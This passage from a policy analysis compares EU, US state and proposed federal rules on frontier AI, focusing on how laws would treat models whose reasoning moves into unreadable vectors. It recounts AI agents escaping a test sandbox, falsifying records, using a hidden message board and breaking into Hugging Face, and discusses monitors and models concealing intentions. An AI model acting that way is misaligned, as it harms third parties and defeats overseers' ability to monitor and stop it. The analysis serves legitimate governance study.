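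This rule would apply to the 40-hour agent earlier than Osogami's would, while its developer was still training it on long software tasks. The developer could not continue without evidence on all these points. But The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they would not address what happens when a customer gives the agent server passwords. A developer could also avoid them by skipping the extra training and connecting an existing model to new tools. A company would know in advance that it was going to run reinforcement learning, but "frontier" would need a definition, most obviously one based on compute.

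OpenAI has since gone further in its own practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI put a large training run on hold in August to wait for more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and Help Net Security reports that the higher security standards caused significant expense and delay.

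The obvious weakness is that the developer both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the people who would approve a run. He would add the board and members of the technical staff. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He thinks full implementation would greatly improve on present practice, but doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

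OpenAI has responded so far by bringing in outside assessors. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is supposed to complement the safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The arrangement does not give the assessors the power to stop a run.

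Independent reviewers would still face a scientific problem. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by deciding what belongs to the system and what conditions it will operate in, and argues that applying these methods to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. For example, the customer's servers are part of the coding agent's environment when it starts work, but the agent can install programs on them and use them to store notes or run copies of itself. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, and calls them an "aspirational north star". Even an incomplete case would require the developer to write down its evidence before continuing, and investigators could check that evidence after an incident.

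Safety cases could also restrict hidden reasoning without a rule about architecture. Apollo will assess several claims, including that reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards "would be detectable". A developer whose model reasoned at length in vectors would struggle to show this without a reliable way to decode them. A regulator could require developers to support the same claim and let them decide how. OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants shared safety thresholds for all frontier developers, and that the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

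Someone would also need the authority to reject an inadequate case. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical expertise to review one, and it agrees that risks now emerge during development. But its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

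## Laws already passed in the European Union and US states

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's law since August 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's law begin in January 2028. None of them limits the architecture a developer may choose, and only the EU's code of practice mentions chains of thought.

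To compare the laws, suppose a company's current model reasons in text, but its next one will pass vectors back to itself for 1,000 steps before writing anything. The company first uses the new model internally as a coding agent, then releases it six months later. Does each law apply during those six months, and does it require the company to report the new design, justify it or give it up?

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

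The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models that could have a significant effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and test it, including with adversarial tests.

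According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Article 101 of the Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

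The Act leaves much of the practical detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs said they expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years.

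The code is an agreed way of complying with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show this in some other way. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. According to the code's own text, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

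### What the code requires about readable reasoning

The EU's code requires developers to submit a filing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises their models. The filing may have to include any loss of readability in a model's reasoning, but developers don't have to measure how far people can monitor that reasoning or report a score. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, an article for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) writes that the position paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report this monitorability, and that the code turns the request into a filing. That is partly right, but the code was probably not a response to the paper, since both came out in the same month.

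Signatories must give the filing, called a Model Report, to the AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. Measure 7.5 requires the report to include whatever the AI Office needs to understand whether the model materially changes the systemic risks in ways that matter for assessing or reducing them. One example is information about how well safety measures work, such as whether "the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". Another is a summary of any new architecture that materially improves efficiency or ability.

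Because these are only examples, a company could leave out a small loss of readability if it had good reason to think the risks had not materially changed. The company would struggle to argue this about the model in the example, which replaces a thousand readable steps with vectors. If the company had relied on reading chains of thought to catch dangerous behaviour, it would have lost one of its safety measures.

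Other parts of the company's report would also reveal the change. The report must include a high-level description of the model's architecture and of how the model differs from the company's earlier ones, and the AI Office can ask for a detailed description (Samwald et al.). The company must also justify why it considers the risks acceptable and state what conditions would make that justification invalid. If the company needs more time, the AI Office can let it submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but an interim report must contain the justification and the information about changed risks.

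The AI Office might learn of a company's plan to move from readable reasoning to vectors before the company carries it out. The Model Report for the current model must describe, at a high level, the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how future models may differ. A signatory generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

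The code also lists methods for "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" among possible safety measures, but doesn't require anyone to use them. Signatories must give some independent evaluators access to a released model's chains of thought, but only "if available". A developer whose model reasons in vectors would have little or no chain of thought to share, and this provision would not require the developer to produce any.

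The code could also stop the new design altogether, because signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But each company chooses and justifies its own criteria, and if it considers vector reasoning acceptable, the code doesn't require it to go back to text. The Commission could still use its own powers under the Act, though it would need to make a legal case that the model breached the Act or posed a serious risk.

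### Training and internal use under the EU rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) calls for signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. They must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a given amount of training compute or a new stage of development. They must always consider loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also lists long-term planning, evading human oversight and "colluding" with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Its security rules treat an AI model as a potential insider threat and recommend sandboxes to stop it from copying itself elsewhere.

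However, the full risk assessment and the Model Report are not due until release. In the example, the company could use its new coding agent internally for six months before having to report on it. If it never sold the model, it would not need to submit a report. Article 2 of the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the code's commitments about development are easiest to apply to models that a company later sells.

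The code's references to a model normally include versions of the company's most advanced models with few or no safeguards, so the code could well apply to GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI tested it. It is much less clear whether the EU rules cover the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents in the July attack.

The rules on incidents are stricter. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the code covered the incident, an initial report would have been due by 25 July, though the Commission couldn't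 yet have penalised OpenAI for reporting late.

Further reports must follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. This analysis would cover some of what OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research left out, but the developer would still write it.

The code also requires a company to update its Model Report if a near miss shows that the company's reasons for considering a model safe no longer hold. If the code covered OpenAI's models, the agents' unauthorised internet access in May could have forced the company to reassess the risks well before July.

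### The shared core of the three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have largely followed it.

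New York's law started out tougher. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to adopt safety plans before releasing a model. The final version cut both maximums by 90% and dropped the requirement to publish the plans before release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final version also defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

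All three laws define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 exceeds the EU's threshold but would fall below this one. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

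A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The developer must follow its framework and must not make materially false statements about these risks.

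The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, listing the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default.

The laws differ mainly in their dates, deadlines and enforcement. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the reporting deadlines for California. A fact sheet by the software distributor Carahsoft gives the penalty figures for Illinois.

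| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
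| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Regulators can require other information, so they might be able to ask how a model reasons.

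California added two more measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither version would have required a developer to report or reverse a change in how its model reasons. Connecticut has also passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

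### Would the July attack have counted?

The state laws require developers to report only a narrowly defined "critical safety incident". The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to produce it does not count.

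Only California's law was in force in July. The attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, so the remaining ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI's agents falsified records, and ExploitGym was not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected its monitors' logs. It could therefore reasonably argue that it had nothing to report, even though hundreds of its agents had broken into another company. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the deadline for reporting it was 4 August.

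The EU code is better suited to this kind of incident because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. A state could fix most of the problem by adding a similar category to its definition.

The state laws are stronger on internal use. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53) requires the regular risk summaries to go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These duties would apply to the coding agent in the example from the start if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

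The laws cover training and evaluation less clearly. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a model's development, but the regular summaries cover only "internal use", which the laws don't define. A company must also explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, but it could argue that its use of a research model with a handful of users, such as the one in the July attack, isn't extensive. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so Anthropic's tests with Irregular would not have required a transparency report.

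### Hidden reasoning under the state laws

No state law requires developers to describe a model's architecture or to report that the model's reasoning has become harder to read. Developers must list the languages a model supports in the transparency report, but they don't have to disclose whether it reasons in any of them.

The developer's own framework could still create a duty, but only if it mentions readable reasoning. Suppose it promises that monitors will read the chain of thought of every coding agent used inside the company. If the new model reasons in vectors, the company can't keep that promise, and the state attorney general could seek a penalty under the RAISE Act. The company can avoid the penalty by changing the framework first. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and no official has to approve either.

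The ban on false statements adds a little protection. A company couldn't knowingly tell the public that it reads its agents' reasoning to prevent catastrophes if the reasoning was no longer readable, but it could comply by saying nothing.

Illinois also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and publish the report with redactions within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could find that a company had promised to read chains of thought but stopped. But the audit covers only whether the developer met the law's requirements, which don't include readable reasoning.

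Employees may notice a change sooner than an annual auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers in Illinois must have an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employees who report each month, and give directors quarterly summaries. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's law has no such provisions. OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the agents' message board before the July attack through a formal channel to directors, if someone on the team had thought the problem serious enough to report.

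The table gives the answers for each law. For the EU, it assumes that the developer has signed the code.

| Law | Does it apply to an agent in training or internal use? | Must the developer report, justify or undo less readable reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly. Developers must assess risk before release, but the Model Report is due only at release. Coverage of models they never sell is doubtful. | **Report and justify:** yes, if the change materially affects systemic risk. **Undo:** only if the developer finds the risk unacceptable or the Commission intervenes. |
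| California SB 53 | Internal use: yes. Training and evaluation: unclear. | No direct duty. The developer must publish and justify a material change to its framework, but can still keep the design. |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but developers must also file a disclosure statement that covers development. | As in California. The regulator might be able to ask about reasoning in the disclosure statement. |
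| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, with annual audits from 2028. | As in New York. An auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework. |

### Enforcement so far

There is very little enforcement to assess. In late November 2026, the Commission had held its powers for less than four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. There appear to be no public fines or recalls under the EU's general-purpose rules, and no public penalties under SB 53. Alabama did not base its subpoena to OpenAI on any of these laws.

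The public may not see some activity under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reports that incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. Their regulators will publish anonymised summaries of incidents, but the first are not due until 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, both states' laws also rule out private lawsuits for violations, which might otherwise have made more information public.

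Staffing could also limit enforcement in Europe. When the code came out, its chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and their statement complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The office would need that expertise to judge whether a new architecture has made reasoning less readable.

### Developers setting their own standards

These disclosure laws largely let companies write the standards they have to meet, which is a common criticism of such laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53's framework as containing "the developer's capability thresholds", and the New York and Illinois laws take the same approach. A company with a vague framework has less to violate than one that makes specific promises, so the laws may discourage developers from promising to keep reasoning readable. The EU code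 is more demanding because it specifies risks that every signatory must consider and requires measurable risk levels for them, but companies still choose those levels.

Supporters reply that publishing a promise makes it enforceable. Before these laws, a company could abandon its safety policy without breaking any rule written for frontier AI. In its findings, the New York legislature acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but argued that not all gave consistent and sufficient information. Regulators also don't yet know enough to set good technical standards for every risk, and a bad standard could be hard to remove. Comparing companies' promises may be a sensible way to learn what a common standard should contain.

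Illinois's audits strengthen that reply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a shift from companies reporting their own compliance to outsiders verifying it. That should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework. The audits do less to fix a framework that was too weak to begin with, because the auditor can recommend better ways to comply but can't impose a stricter standard.

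The state penalties are also small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could count as a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. Under EU rules, the same company could face a fine of at least €15 million. If moving its models' reasoning to vectors gave a developer a real commercial advantage, the state penalties alone would probably not stop it from breaking a promise to keep it readable.

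The EU's approach is the easiest to build on for hidden reasoning, since signatories already have to report some losses of readability in their models' reasoning. A state could require the same information in its transparency reports, and Illinois's auditors could check it. However, a bill in Congress may prevent both steps. The office of one of its backers says it would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

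## Bills before the US Congress and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act is the bill that could override the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It competes with several other bills and drafts, and with a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September. None of the bills had become law by early December. The bills differ most in how much danger the government must demonstrate before it can stop a model.

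### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations of training compute. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and must report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
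- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send the department regular summaries of the risks from internal use.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a verifier that the government has licensed.

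The spending criterion is a useful addition because a well-funded laboratory may have little revenue. Such a laboratory would fall below the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold but could easily count as large under this bill.

The bill also gives companies less freedom to write their own standards. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

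A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as such an incident, even if no one is injured. It doesn't define loss of control, but the term would probably cover hundreds of agents leaving a sandbox and attacking another company. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 23 July to report if its research model passed the compute threshold.

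### Licensed verifiers

The annual auditor would check only whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether that framework and the rest of the company's safety work are good enough. To be licensed as a verifier, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit the tests and methods it plans to use. It would then get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time.

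If the verifier recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. The verifier must report again within seven days if it finds that a material change to a model has invalidated an earlier conclusion. It must tell the commerce secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. However, the bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that explains its response on time and then rejects the advice.

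The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this design because Congress would not have to put detailed technical standards into law. That is an advantage in a field where good practice changes every few months. But the resulting standard is loose. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could defend a very dangerous model by predicting enormous benefits.

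Developers would also choose their own verifiers, which could reward lenient ones. The bill tries to prevent this by revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct. The duty to hire a verifier would begin no earlier than a year after the department licenses one that can take clients, so a shortage of qualified organisations would delay the most demanding part of the law.

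### When the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending. The bill defines a catastrophe much as the state laws do and uses the same thresholds, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, which leaves the secretary a lot of discretion.

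A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. The secretary would normally have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Orders would also apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer couldn't copy its abilities into a new model. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

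The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary would choose the hearing officer, and until the order became final, courts could consider only constitutional objections. After that, the company could get the order overturned in court only by showing that it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

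Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The thresholds for deaths and damage are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review developers and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Baker Botts writes that the government could block a model's release or use, but does not mention stopping its training.

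A court order need not be too slow, since judges can act within hours in an emergency. It would be harder to convince a judge of a risk on this scale, because most of the evidence is inside the company and, as Baker Botts points out, no disclosed incident has yet caused such harm. The limits in Anthropic's draft deserve scrutiny because Anthropic is one of the companies the law would restrain. The draft does protect developers from a government that might use safety powers to punish a company it dislikes. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

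### What a kill switch would have to do

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would need the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would also have to consider milder options, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. An abrupt shutdown could itself be dangerous if a hospital or power company depended on the system.

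The government could give orders only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, a much lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's. An incident also counts, even if it causes no harm, when a system resists shutdown, hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

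A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would fail, and the company would have to go to court to challenge the order. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day.

The bill fits the July attack poorly. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A court might decide that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but this is unclear from the text. The bill is also written for systems that companies offer to others, which would probably exclude the research model behind most of the attack. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was unable to switch its agents off. Its staff did not know what the agents were doing, and a kill switch would not have helped them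 find out.

### A permanent ban on superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes the most restrictive measure, a permanent ban on developing or deploying any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would not depend on an incident or evidence of an imminent risk. It would also cover systems that could easily be modified to reach that level, and those capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Development of advanced AI would also stop until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that the United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the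 world.

Parts of the definition may already apply to existing models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July. If meeting one criterion is enough, the permanent ban could cover existing models as well as hypothetical future ones.

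During the pause, the government would not have to prove that any particular model was dangerous, and afterwards developers would presumably have to satisfy the new regulator before going ahead. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also puts the burden on developers, though less heavily. According to Biometric Update, developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing a system.

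### Controlling agents after release

The Stop Rogue AI Act is aimed at organisations that have AI agents operating on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, would write guidance on how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time, and revoke their access at any moment. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. The standards would be voluntary for other companies.

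Verified identities could have helped Hugging Face work out whose agents had attacked it. But an agent that breaks in with exposed passwords is unlikely to present a verified identity, so the standards would mostly help a network's owner notice an agent that doesn't belong there. They would not address how a developer trains or tests a model.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June, would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers to let people use agents of their own choice (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). For example, an Amazon customer could send an independent agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interests. Companies would have to register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission, keep records of what the agents do and avoid acting against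 their users.

These rules concern loyalty and competition. An agent could serve a shopper faithfully and still run on a model that its developer cannot monitor. But Goodman warns that verifying an agent's loyalty is a very hard technical problem, and hidden reasoning would make it harder.

### The accord as an alternative to a law

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), calls it voluntary. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

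The accord took effect without Congress and involves most of the leading American developers, so it achieved in a day some of what the FRONTIER Act might take years to do. But no official can enforce it. If an external auditor finds that a new model is dangerous, the company can proceed anyway or leave the accord. A law would at least let the government fine a company for refusing an audit or ignoring an order to stop.

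| Proposal and status in early December 2026 | When could the government stop a model? | Who has to prove what? | Could it reach hidden reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: introduced, in committee | When it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including during development | Commerce must support its order with adequate evidence | Yes, indirectly, through framework rules, verifiers or an emergency order |
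| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced | After a covered incident | Homeland Security must determine that an incident occurred; the company must then contest the order | Only if the model hides something from a monitor |
| Anthropic's draft: private | When a judge agrees that it poses a near-term risk of severe harm | Commerce must persuade the judge | Possibly, through outside evaluations |
| Sanders-Casar bill: introduced, according to Crowell & Moring | Before anyone builds it | Developers would probably have to satisfy a new regulator | Yes, if the regulator chose to write such a rule |
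| Stop Rogue AI Act: introduced | Never; network owners could block agents | No burden on developers | No |
| AI AGENT Act: discussion draft | Never on safety grounds | Certified agents get a presumption of compliance | No |
| White House accord: signed | Never | Nobody has a legal burden | Only if companies choose to address it |

### Reaching hidden reasoning without naming it

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act mentions a model's architecture or its chain of thought. The company discussed earlier, whose next coding agent will replace a thousand readable steps with vectors, will use the agent internally for six months before releasing it. If the company is very large, the FRONTIER Act's verifier would have access throughout that period. The verifier might well decide that the new design invalidates an earlier approval, especially one that relied on monitors reading the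 chain of thought, and could recommend a return to text.

The under secretary could also require every framework to explain how a company will monitor a model whose reasoning nobody can read. A rule prohibiting such a design would be harder to defend in court. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer could argue that Congress had authorised requirements for safety plans, not for network designs.

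An emergency order could go further, because the bill allows restrictions that depend on "specified safeguards". The secretary could let the company run the agent only while monitors can read its reasoning. But the secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials have less evidence for that finding when a model reasons in vectors. Hidden reasoning can therefore protect a developer from intervention when the government has the burden of proof. If the developer had to show that its model was safe, the missing evidence would count against the developer.

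The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar problem. Its provision on concealing intentions from a monitor applies only when the system itself does the concealing. In this example the developer made the reasoning unreadable, so the developer could argue that the model had concealed nothing.

### Overriding state law

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would cover laws that states have already passed, but the summary from Trahan's office names all three state frontier laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws such as those on fraud and privacy.

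This would block the easiest steps a state could take towards regulating hidden reasoning. A state could not require developers to report that a model's reasoning had become less readable, because the bill covers disclosures about a model's characteristics when they relate to catastrophic risk. Illinois could not have its auditors check such a report either. The text does not seem to cover a state law banning an architecture, since a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, but a developer would dispute that reading.

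Supporters of preemption want to avoid fifty different state laws. This argument is fairly weak for frontier safety so far, because New York and Illinois largely copied California, but it would become stronger if states set different technical requirements. Opponents include the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that states have been a backstop while Congress has failed to act.

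Both were responding to a wider draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, with the ban then expiring unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date. The Trump administration had already tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the December 2025 order threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, and that this effort had stalled in the courts.

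### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass AI laws while Congress debates whether to override them.

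The FRONTIER Act has changed as a result. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the bill, possibly without him. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could add requirements on readable reasoning. It would also require more incident reporting, and disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes.

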